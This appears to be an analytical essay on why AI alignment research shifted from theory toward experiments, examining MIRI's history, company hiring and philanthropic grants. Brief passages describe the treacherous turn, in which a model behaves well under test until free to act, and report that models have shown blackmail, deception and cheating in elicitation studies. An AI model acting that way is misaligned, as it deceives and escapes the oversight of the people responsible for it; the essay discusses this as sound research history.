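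Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI complicates this case. The grant was made in March 2017, a few months before the first human feedback paper appeared, when Open Philanthropy's advisers had already formed a view of deep learning's prospects. The money was for general support, not for a particular experiment. Still, Open Philanthropy was backing machine learning well before language models were any good, so GPT-3 can't have been the reason.

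Counts of people and papers suggest a slower shift to experiments than the table does. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected forum posts and preprints and used software to sort them into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The largest cluster, which they labelled alignment foundations, contained 988 of the 3,201 articles, compared with 593 in the cluster that covers language models. Foundational work was still the largest part of the accumulated literature two years after GPT-3.

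That total includes everything from earlier years, so it would lag behind any change in what people were writing. It also depends on a few prolific authors. The five most productive writers in the foundations cluster wrote or co-wrote 444 articles. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that two articles on similar subjects may use quite different methods.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists technical safety organizations with their founding dates and estimates the full-time staff of each. Of the 69 organizations in its table, 13 were founded before 2020, 26 from 2020 to 2022, and 30 later. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, too late to explain the 26 founded from 2020 to 2022, though GPT-3 could explain them. Philanthropic funding for AI safety was also growing in those years, so the founding dates fit either language models or increased funding as the explanation.

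The same table puts eight of about 604 active staff in agent foundations, or 1.3%. Adding ARC's four theorists brings the total to 12. The table assumes that MIRI had ten researchers in 2017, and adding the small agent foundations group CORAL also gives 12 for that year. On these numbers, theory hardly shrank, and its share fell almost entirely because the rest of the field grew. The estimates are rough, however. The author guessed staff numbers partly from team pages and research output, and assumed each organization had been the same size since its founding, which the author conceded made the early totals too high. The table also leaves out most independent researchers, which matters because many theorists worked alone.

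### Failures that weak models may not show

Experiments on present models may be easy and popular but irrelevant if those models lack the dangerous features of much stronger ones. The worst case is the treacherous turn, in which a model that seeks power and can detect that it is in training behaves well until it is free to act, and so passes every test. A model too weak to recognize its situation can't do this, so a method that works on it may fail on stronger models.

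Cotra accepted that this was a weakness of her proposal and was unsure how much near-term work would help. She expected smaller versions of treachery to appear first, in models that couldn't yet do catastrophic harm, and thought researchers used to working with real models would be most likely to find and understand them. She added that only some conceptual research aimed at a long-term solution to treachery, and that nobody knew whether it would produce one. Much of the danger also came from more ordinary failures, which experiments could address.

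Part of her forecast has come true. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that researchers who set out to elicit misbehaviour from AI models have found blackmail, deception and cheating. Theorists had long predicted such failures, and experimenters can now study them.

The hardest part of the objection is still unanswered. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 human feedback paper, told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody had yet seen how well current methods would work on them. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a central challenge as finding concrete work today that will help in a world radically transformed by AI.

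These experimenters continued their experiments and seem to think that a partial test is better than none, which is reasonable as long as there is no better theoretical test. A theorem about ideal reasoners may also fail to apply to a superhuman neural network. Even if the argument that better models favored experiments is wrong, it can explain the shift to empirical work as long as researchers believed it.

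### Unfunded researchers and cheaper theorems

If better models caused the shift to experiments, researchers not funded by grantmakers should have shifted too, and many did. AI companies produced all four landmark papers, and Cotra guessed in 2021 that spending on training models with human demonstrations and feedback might be as high as hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. Keyword searches for preprints on human feedback and related training methods return 43 for 2022, 275 for 2023 and 1,777 for 2025. These searches are crude, and most of the researchers probably wanted more useful models and had no special interest in alignment. But grantmakers' preferences can hardly explain growth on this scale.

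Company researchers have employers with products to sell, so their choices reflect commercial interests as well as scientific judgement. University researchers with secure jobs would be a better test of whether language models made experiments the better scientific choice. The publication Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calling safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments that had long dismissed it. Yet David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Better models could therefore draw researchers into experiments and out of universities.

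Christiano fits this prediction least well. He had access to the models, a team and a salary, but he chose theory. Although he is only one person, his choice shows that GPT-3 did not make experiments the obvious choice for everyone who understood it.

The explanation also implies that theory should recover if AI makes it take less work, and 2026 is the first chance to test this. That year, AI systems proved famous open conjectures and turned very long human proofs into a form that a computer can check. Funders also made some new grants for theory. An alignment theorist can now get help with a proof that might once have taken months. No good count yet shows whether theory's share of people or papers has risen, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction is correct.

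The effect may be modest because AI has made experiments cheaper too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which four AI agents survey the literature and five others then work in parallel on a known alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each of the five picks a method, writes a short paper about it, trains a model and submits it to a separate evaluator, whose scores go on a shared leaderboard. If the costs of proving a theorem and running an experiment fall by the same factor, their relative appeal doesn't change.

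The agents also need a score they can try to raise, just as an AI mathematician needs a precise statement to prove. In agent foundations, much of the work was finding that statement. If AI helps less with that than with proofs and benchmarks, it will most benefit the work that is easiest to check, in both theory and experiments, and the early stage of theory, before problems are precisely defined, will remain about as slow and as hard to fund as it was in 2017.

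## The case that theorists lost confidence in their own programmes

Theorists can give up on theory even when they have enough funding and no funder is asking for results. If most theorists left under those conditions, grant criteria had little to do with theory's decline. MIRI's history is the best test of this because MIRI was the main home of agent foundations and explained its changes of plan in public. Between 2016 and 2024, it started two new research programmes, scaled both back, turned to politics and parted with its agent foundations team.

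### A theory of machine learning

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda, on the safety of advanced systems built with methods like existing machine learning. Half of the team, including Jessica Taylor, who led the work, was to spend most of its time on it for at least a year. MIRI said it added the agenda because progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple neural networks might be powerful enough for AGI.

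The agenda listed eight problems. In one, a classifier learns to recognize tanks from pictures in which every tank is under a cloudy sky and every scene without a tank is sunny. When it is shown a tank in sunshine, it should detect that its training data doesn't settle the answer and ask a person. In another, a system studies 100 burritos and has to make more without producing tiny ones that barely count as burritos.

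MIRI wanted formal models and theoretical tools for these problems, so the agenda was still theoretical. In August, MIRI (2016) said it also hoped the new topic would encourage machine learning researchers to work on alignment. MIRI had little money to spare. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than its income, and had about $2.5 million in reserve in 2016. Late in 2016, MIRI still called itself "fairly funding-constrained".

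The agenda faded within about a year. Taylor and her colleague Patrick LaVictoire had left by the time of MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says the agenda faded because the work had seemed "less obviously tractable" than the other agendas and its researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms. It is unclear whether the doubts came before the departures. Lack of money can't have been the reason, since MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and spent just under $2.1 million.

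The first programme that MIRI cut back was therefore the kind of theory that deep learning should have made more relevant. MIRI remained confident in agent foundations. Early in 2017, executive director Nate Soares predicted that year's progress in each area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Decision theory later scored 3 and work on how a reasoner can model a world that contains it scored 2, both as predicted. Work on delegating tasks safely to an AI system or a successor scored 4, though he had predicted 1. MIRI scored its own work, so the scores are poor evidence of quality but fairly good evidence of what its leaders believed.

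### Engineers for a theorist's problem

By April 2017, MIRI had begun to explore another set of research directions. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) attributes the change to senior staff coming to expect AGI sooner. They cited growing investment and the success of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, which had needed fewer new ideas than they would have guessed. They still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, but shorter timelines changed which research could produce useful results in time.

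*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new work in general terms. Researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for alternatives to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. They hoped to find a method that was as broadly useful but produced systems people could understand from the start. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited about logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by this work either.

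The new directions also made hiring easier. Agent foundations had needed unusual mathematicians whose research taste closely matched MIRI's, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the software. MIRI (2017) planned to hire around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, while continuing its work on agent foundations.

MIRI was moving towards code and experiments at about the same time as the rest of the field, but its work was hardly part of the empirical turn. Its engineers were trying to replace gradient descent, while most other experimenters were studying the networks that gradient descent produces. The work was also a bad fit for a funder who wanted checkable results. Soares expected most outsiders to see it as academic and of no practical use. He admitted that the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract argument, and by then MIRI kept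 much of its research private.

### What failed in 2020

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort (MIRI, 2020). He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the reason was speed. He wrote that the field was working to a deadline, and that a project moving too slowly should make way for one with a real chance of finishing.

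Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to different experiments. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, because its plans were unsettled and it had already received strong support. It listed about $6.4 million in contributions for the year, most of it from Open Philanthropy. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it had moved staff out of the city during the pandemic. MIRI was therefore spending more than it took in, but it would have held the fundraiser if it had been desperate for money.

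Soares's verdict was about the engineering-heavy directions of 2017. Work on agent foundations continued, and MIRI named two theoretical frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020. One of them, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, addresses a weakness in the usual models, which assume an agent and an environment that exchange information through a fixed channel. In Garrabrant's framework, the division between agent and environment depends on how one chooses to describe the situation.

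The other framework, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, is about reasoners whose hypotheses don't include the true one. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. This can go badly wrong if the truth isn't on the list, and a reasoner much smaller than the world around it can't list every possibility.

MIRI gave up on a programme of software and experiments while its pure theorists kept working. A requirement for measurable results would more likely have ended the theoretical work and kept the experiments going.

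### From research to warnings

MIRI (2024) wrote that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to governance and raising public awareness in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and everywhere else, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. They now considered human extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI development.

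MIRI's yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It had run no fundraiser since 2019, which it attributed to large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research ambitions. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had the money to continue its research if its leaders had wanted to.

MIRI's pessimism extended to experimental work. In 2020, it already doubted most of the alignment proposals it had seen and expected its next projects to look unlike whatever was popular elsewhere. Its loss of confidence explains a decline in theory at one organization, but it can't explain why experiments grew so quickly at others, because MIRI's people thought experiments were failing too and went into politics instead.

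### The theorists who still wanted to continue

MIRI announced in its newsletter in 2024 that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

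One reader asked why an organization that wanted to halt AI development wouldn't fund the research that a halt would allow time for. Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at MIRI and generally posted in a personal capacity, replied that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations" to keep supporting it themselves. He still thought it was good that such work existed, and said MIRI was open to alignment projects that would be valuable only if there were a pause.

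If time were the only problem, a successful halt would solve it and make slow theoretical work much more attractive. MIRI's leaders must therefore have thought a halt was unlikely, or had doubts about agent foundations that more time wouldn't remove. Bensinger's reply to the reader is consistent with either explanation.

The theorists had not given up. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision about the team's future, and later on grant applications and a job search. He had not yet found funding, but was mostly putting that worry aside to get back to research. Someone helping the team find a new home at first thought MIRI's decision was a very bad move, but after talking to the theorists concluded that they would be better off raising their own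 money than staying at an organization with little hope for their work.

In the earlier formula, $w$ is the proportion of researchers who want to continue and $f$ is the proportion of those whom funders renew. Here $f$ fell, because Soares and Yudkowsky had lost confidence and were in the position of a funder towards the theorists. They applied something close to a relevance criterion with a deadline. The newsletter praises the team's "stellar work" and does not suggest that it was too hard to judge. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, was still more positive in a comment on the fundraising appeal that MIRI (2025) published late the next year, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

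MIRI's agent foundations researchers left in June 2024, too late to explain most of the field's turn to empirical work, which had happened while MIRI was still paying them. By that June, ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half, and most of the field's technical organizations had already opened. The departure may have made theory's position worse afterward.

### Theory outside MIRI

If theorists in general had lost confidence, other theory groups should have closed or changed direction too, but Kosoy's group did neither. Her programme uses learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, to study agents. In 2024 it was part of ALTER, an Israeli organization that also works on AI policy and biological risks. ALTER (2024) said its core work was not fully funded and that it was applying for more money, partly for Kosoy's research.

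By mid-2025, according to ALTER, Kosoy's team had become a separate organization and received new support. Appel had presented a paper at COLT, a conference on learning theory, and Kosoy had a new preprint and an article forthcoming in a machine learning journal. She and Appel were also starting on new questions. One member, Gergely Szuchs, had left to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment. He may have lost interest in theory, but the programme as a whole was growing.

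The survival of Kosoy's team shows that some theorists from MIRI's circle kept their confidence long after 2020, and that lack of money was a more immediate threat to them than doubt. The comparison with MIRI is complicated, however, because the team publishes theorems that academic reviewers can check. Funders might not have been as patient with work at an earlier and vaguer stage.

Christiano's group, ARC, also continued, although Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, in 2024. ARC has stayed very small compared with the experimental groups. Neither his move nor ARC's size necessarily means that he or the group lost confidence in their research.

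Groups that survive are easier to find than individuals who quietly stop. A graduate student who tries agent foundations for a year and decides that it is hopeless rarely publishes an explanation. Many independent theorists could therefore have lost confidence, like Wentworth's hypothetical Alice, even though these groups carried on.

### Did the beliefs follow the money?

A sceptic could accept MIRI's account of its reasons and still think that money shaped them. People tend to find good arguments for whatever pays their salaries. If MIRI's leaders knew that funders doubted agent foundations, they might, without any dishonesty, have come to doubt it too, or at least have started projects that funders would like better.

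If funding drove MIRI's beliefs about its research, MIRI should have changed direction when money was short or when a change promised to bring in more. The table shows the funds MIRI received or held before and after each decision.

| Decision | Money before | Money after |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning agenda, May 2016 | Income of about $1.6 million in 2015 | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy later in 2016 |
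| Engineering-heavy directions, by April 2017 | Income of $2.29 million in 2016 | $1.01 million from an Ethereum investor by July; $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy in October |
| Verdict of failure, December 2020 | About $6.4 million in 2020 | About $20 million from two donors by May 2021 |
| Turn to policy and communications, 2023 | No fundraiser since 2019 | $12.9 million from two donors in 2026 |
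| Parting with the agent foundations team, June 2024 | No fundraiser since 2019 | $16 million in reserve at the end of the year |

The sceptic's best case is 2016. MIRI was short of money, and it announced a machine learning agenda at about the time Open Philanthropy was reviewing its theoretical papers. Open Philanthropy could have influenced the agenda even though MIRI announced it before receiving the grant, because Open Philanthropy had been talking informally to MIRI's staff for years. Taylor's announcement thanked Christiano for some of the agenda's first ideas, and Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for discussions. All four people thanked were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and took part in its review of MIRI. Open Philanthropy then cited the new agenda as one reason to think that MIRI's research might improve.

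The overlap could be innocent, because few people in 2016 knew much about both alignment and deep learning, and a theorist starting a machine learning agenda would have wanted to talk to those four whoever was paying. MIRI then cut back the agenda that Open Philanthropy had hoped for, in the same year that it received much more money from the funder, which also counts against the sceptic.

MIRI's new directions of 2017 came before that year's biggest gifts. Open Philanthropy awarded its $3.75 million in October, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), at least five months after MIRI had published its plans. Money did affect how far MIRI could take them. Soares wrote that recent financial success had allowed MIRI to pursue new directions in addition to the old, and MIRI had said since 2015 that it would add other lines of research once it could afford them. However,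 an early version of the work had begun about three years before his 2018 update, and therefore before the 2017 gifts.

The clearest evidence against the sceptic is from 2021. Five months after MIRI published the verdict of failure, a cryptocurrency investor gave it $15.6 million, its largest donation ever, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million (MIRI, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million a year of the larger gift until 2025, but there was no condition on the kind of research. If MIRI's beliefs had followed its money, it would have become more hopeful about research at that point, but it kept cutting back.

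The turn to policy was a financial risk. MIRI did not know how many of its research donors would also fund its campaigning, although it thought the simpler message might be easier to fund. It did well in the end. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists a largest gift of $10 million, from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer. That gift came about three years after the turn, so MIRI's leaders are very unlikely to have changed their beliefs in order to get it.

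Secure funding may also have made it easier to admit failure. An organization that depends on its next grant takes a serious risk if it announces that its main project hasn't worked. MIRI had reserves and loyal donors, so it could say this publicly. Theorists on six-month grants may have had the same doubts but left them out of their applications, or stopped applying without explaining why.

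## The case that AI companies hired the field into empirical work

A theorist who ran short of money or confidence could also join an AI company. OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic had large computers and unreleased models, and they could pay far more than a typical grant. They needed people to train and test those models, so a theorist who joined was likely to run experiments. If enough theorists joined, the field could have become empirical without any grant-maker asking for measurable results.

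### Managers instead of grant committees

Filan says Paul Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, Christiano recalls that he first considered an experiment in which a program would stand in for the person giving feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people straight away would be more compelling, and the experiment became one of the field's most influential.

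Grants could hardly compete with what the companies offered. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of alignment research at the companies, one participant guessed that a job making AI more capable would pay ten times their current income, though safety jobs may pay differently. Grants were even less able to cover the cost of the companies' computing power. Ngo writes that Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized chips. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $37,000.

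Company researchers also don't have to meet a funder's measurability requirement. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team studying how people can supervise very capable AI systems, wrote in reply to Ngo that he now publishes less. Some of his work applies obvious techniques, and some involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes the models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues to publish it. His managers can judge this work, but a grant committee would never see much of it.

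Managers may themselves prefer visible progress. Another participant argued that AI companies naturally work on problems that are easy to recognize and neglect the rest. Marks defends a similar preference on scientific grounds, because he thinks practical applications help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones. He also thinks Ngo overrates his own ability to recognize progress by argument alone. A demand for checkable results could therefore have shaped company research too, but more patient funders couldn't have removed that demand.

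### From theoretical proposals to human feedback

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, but has since left and now works on agent foundations. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up the technology they were worried about. He calls their approach "pragmatic alignment", by which he means that they accepted almost any argument that a project would have good consequences and almost never called out colleagues who misused such arguments.

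His story starts with three theoretical proposals from around 2018 for how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to judge alone. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands those to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. A new system learns to imitate the whole arrangement, and the process repeats with that system. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate between two AI systems. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses AI assistants to help people evaluate the next system's work.

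Ngo says that whatever merits these ideas had were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering that Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei did. They trained systems on human feedback, first in toy environments and then with language models. He sees very little difference between this work and what a far-sighted person would have done if they only wanted more capable AI.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models, partly on the grounds that they would help alignment research. According to Ngo, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. By 2021, several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, were working on WebGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. WebGPT let a model browse the internet, and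 Ngo remembers the argument that models would be more honest if they could look things up.

At DeepMind, the few people who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that it would need a real or simulated body, and the company paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Irving changed that when he arrived from OpenAI. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. In this case, an alignment researcher helped persuade the company to do the experiments, which doesn't fit well with a simple version of the hiring explanation, in which a company has experiments to run and recruits theorists to run them.

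In Anthropic's first paper, on a general language assistant, Askell and colleagues said they were tackling alignment directly rather than in theory because capable language models had arrived. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building an assistant to have something to align. He adds that Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified human feedback as a first step towards better methods of supervision, and that the next step largely never came. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems.

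Ngo blames this partly on money and prestige. He wrote in the discussion that people want to work somewhere prestigious that pays well, and that once there they tend to do what their colleagues approve of. He says these motives were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano had published his defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, in answer to earlier critics. He writes that by 2015 he thought the simplest plausible approach was to have people evaluate an AI system's actions and train it on their judgements, though he expected this to run into trouble once the actions became too hard to evaluate. But most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong later. Amplification and debate also depended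 on learning from expensive feedback, so nobody could build them until that worked.

He therefore saw human feedback as groundwork for the theoretical proposals. He hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models by around the end of 2018, but an early language model prototype in 2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. His schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. In the discussion under his post, he said he had made a big miscalculation in expecting debate and similar methods to start working with fairly small models, and he was off by a factor of about 100.

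The dates support part of this defence. Christiano first wrote about the approach two years before he started full-time at OpenAI, so the company didn't convert him to it, though it did give him colleagues, computers and eventually a team. His account and much of Ngo's can both be true, because a researcher can sincerely plan to return to a theoretical proposal and still spend years on the engineering that comes first. Marks wrote that while reading about Christiano's choices in Ngo's history, he kept thinking he would have made the same ones.

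Oliver Habryka, who helps run the LessWrong forum, argued that human feedback was the main reason for ChatGPT's success and that ChatGPT had brought something like $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without human feedback. He found it a more compelling objection that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. Both men describe a company where people who cared about alignment spent their time building models, which matters more to the question of why theory lost ground than their dispute over whether the work did harm.

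Neither Ngo nor Christiano is neutral. Ngo says he is writing his history largely to persuade talented people to do more foundational research. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, though in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) he says this is not an endorsement of the company's safety practices. In the discussion there, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. That promise may have made his 2023 defence less frank about OpenAI.

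A commenter on *What just happened?* pointed out that if money and prestige explain so much, it is surprising that Christiano and Hilton left OpenAI for a group as small as ARC. Ngo answered that the returns from working at such a company diminish after a few years, so he isn't surprised when people leave. That is reasonable, but the explanation then allows for both staying and leaving, so one or two careers can't test it.

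According to Jan Kulveit, his Prague research group ACS discussed in early 2023 several ways to make language models more capable, but decided not to pursue or publish them and went on with the theory of agents composed of other agents. He thinks the other choice might have made the group larger and its members richer and better known. Instead, ACS had trouble keeping people and getting funding, although its funding improved in 2026. Its experience fits both explanations, since company hiring could account for the lost staff and grant criteria for the trouble getting funding.

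### How many people the companies hired

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts safety researchers by employer. It estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. For companies, he tried to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

| Employer in 2025 | Technical safety staff | Share of 604 |
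|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2% |
| Meta | 5 | 1% |
| All four companies | 90 | 15% |
| METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute | 100 | 17% |
| Agent foundations groups and ARC | 12 | 2% |

The company figures are probably too low. One commenter put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. McAleese conceded that he might have missed people, especially those who work on safety part-time. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees by 2025, so its figure would rise a lot if even a small fraction of them worked part-time on safety.

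The data are even less useful for showing how the companies' share changed over time. With every organization fixed at its 2025 size, his table implies that DeepMind and OpenAI employed 45 of about 110 researchers in 2017, or 41% of the field, and that the share at companies fell to 15% by 2025. That fall is almost certainly an artefact of the fixed sizes.

Habryka has given a much higher estimate, that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the leading companies. He gave no method, and talent is hard to measure. For his estimate to fit McAleese's headcount, the average researcher at the four companies would have to count for almost six times as much as the average researcher elsewhere. Either the companies' researchers are much more talented on average, or the headcount misses many of their staff, or Habryka's estimate is too high.

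Direct hiring explains less of the empirical turn than one might expect from either estimate, because theorists were also rare outside the companies. Without the four companies' 90 researchers, theorists would be 12 of the remaining 514 people, or 2.3% of the field instead of 2.0%. Adding hundreds of uncounted company researchers wouldn't change the 2.3%, because they would be excluded too.

Companies could also have hired people who would otherwise have become theorists. If that were true of a third of the 90, then without company hiring theory would have had 42 people, or about 7% of the field. That would be a big gain for theory, but experiments would still dominate. For hiring to be the main cause, it must also have changed what people worked on before they had a company job, or while they hoped for one.

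### The philanthropists' part

The hiring explanation competes with the charge against funders only if the companies hired independently of philanthropy, and OpenAI's hiring was not entirely independent. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI an eighth as much, also over three years.

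The benefits Open Philanthropy expected included "improved career options" for leading thinkers who wanted to do safety-focused AI research. The funder was therefore deliberately helping to create company jobs in the field. It also thought industry might become more important than universities as AI advanced, and that an organization building advanced AI would have far more influence than one that worked only on reducing the risks.

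Open Philanthropy's reasons for the OpenAI grant had little to do with measurable results. It said it was willing to invest a lot for a fairly small chance of very large impact, and that working closely with OpenAI would probably do more good than supporting any particular line of research. It planned to judge the grant by asking whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading group, and whether its leaders shared the funder's aims. OpenAI didn't have to produce a checkable research result. The grant is good evidence that a funder helped build the company route, but the criterion it used was closer to relevance than to measurability.

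OpenAI would probably have hired researchers without Open Philanthropy's grant. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, and Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in 2023 was more than 300 times the size of the grant. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes a later interview in which Karnofsky said the board seat was meant to help with governance at a crucial early time. On that view, the grant mattered more for influence over OpenAI than for hiring.

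Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that its advisers Amodei and Christiano, by then both OpenAI researchers, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Even if the grant had paid nobody's salary, the funder's preferences could hardly have developed separately from those of the company's researchers. A later shift in grants towards experiments might partly reflect the views of people who were already running experiments at companies.

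Grants also pay for training programmes such as MATS, where some of the mentors work at AI companies. When a participant later takes a job at an AI company, a philanthropist has paid for part of that company's recruitment. The effect on the field's shift to empirical work depends on how many participants took such jobs and what they would have done otherwise. A participant who already knew machine learning might have joined the company anyway.

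A commenter on *What just happened?* described how this can affect research, using the example of AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Redwood Research had developed it for reasons that many newcomers didn't fully understand. In the commenter's view, small grants from Coefficient Giving and the structure of training programmes made newcomers start building things on their third day. They might have done better to read and think for six weeks, then spend two weeks proposing experiments for companies to run. The commenter also suspected that mentors would have welcomed this approach more than the newcomers realized.

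In that case, short grants, a mentor's expectations and the companies' needs all pushed people toward experiments, and it is hard to say which mattered most. But training programmes don't have to lead to experiments. Ngo says in the discussion that several MATS participants are working with him on agent foundations.

### Where experiments should dominate most

If company hiring caused the shift to experiments, experimental work should be most common among people whose usual next step is a company job. Doctoral students in machine learning should have moved further from theory than mathematicians did, and participants in mentoring programs should have moved further if their mentors worked at companies rather than universities. The effect should also have grown after 2021, when Anthropic joined OpenAI and DeepMind in competing for researchers. People who didn't want a company job, or couldn't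 get one, should have stayed with theory longer, even if they applied to the same funders as everyone else.

The evidence from location is mixed. ACS in Prague and Vanessa Kosoy's group, which began within an Israeli organization, kept working on theory far from the main offices of the American companies. But MIRI kept its agent foundations team in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI, until 2024. With only three groups, all known for their theory, this comparison shows little about how location affects a typical researcher.

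Former employees provide another test, because people who leave with savings and a reputation are freer to choose what they work on. Christiano, Hilton and Ngo all turned to theory after leaving OpenAI. A commenter on *What just happened?* suggested that Ngo's years at the companies had provided some of the resources that let him work on whatever interested him. If so, company pay drew people away from theory for a while and later helped at least one of them return. But three well-known people are too few to show what former employees usually do, and others have left companies for experimental work elsewhere.

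Marks's career advice fits the prediction less well. He thinks people who want to improve the world will very rarely do best by helping their favourite AI company get ahead. The better options he lists include METR, Redwood Research, Truthful AI, Transluce, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, and company safety teams. All of them mainly do experimental work, and all but the safety teams are outside the companies. When he wrote this in 2026, most of the obvious alternatives to a company job were also experimental.

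## How much money went to theory and to experiments

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety researchers, but the big philanthropies list most of their grants, with names and amounts. If grant criteria pushed theory out, money for theorists should have shrunk, or at least grown more slowly than money for experiments. The lists are poorly suited to testing this because someone has to sort the grants into theory and experiments by hand. They do show that clearly theoretical work was a small part of the largest funder's spending from early on, though how small depends on how one classifies a handful of recipients.

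### Barnes's count

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's grants for *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024). He downloaded the funder's list, kept the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and removed those for policy. He gave each remaining grant a research area, such as interpretability or evaluations, and grouped the areas into five clusters: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluating, fieldbuilding, and other. He classified most grants by name alone and warned that the results contained errors.

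By his count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants so far that year. About $19 million of that (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through one request for proposals on testing language models. Other technical grants had fallen steeply.

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

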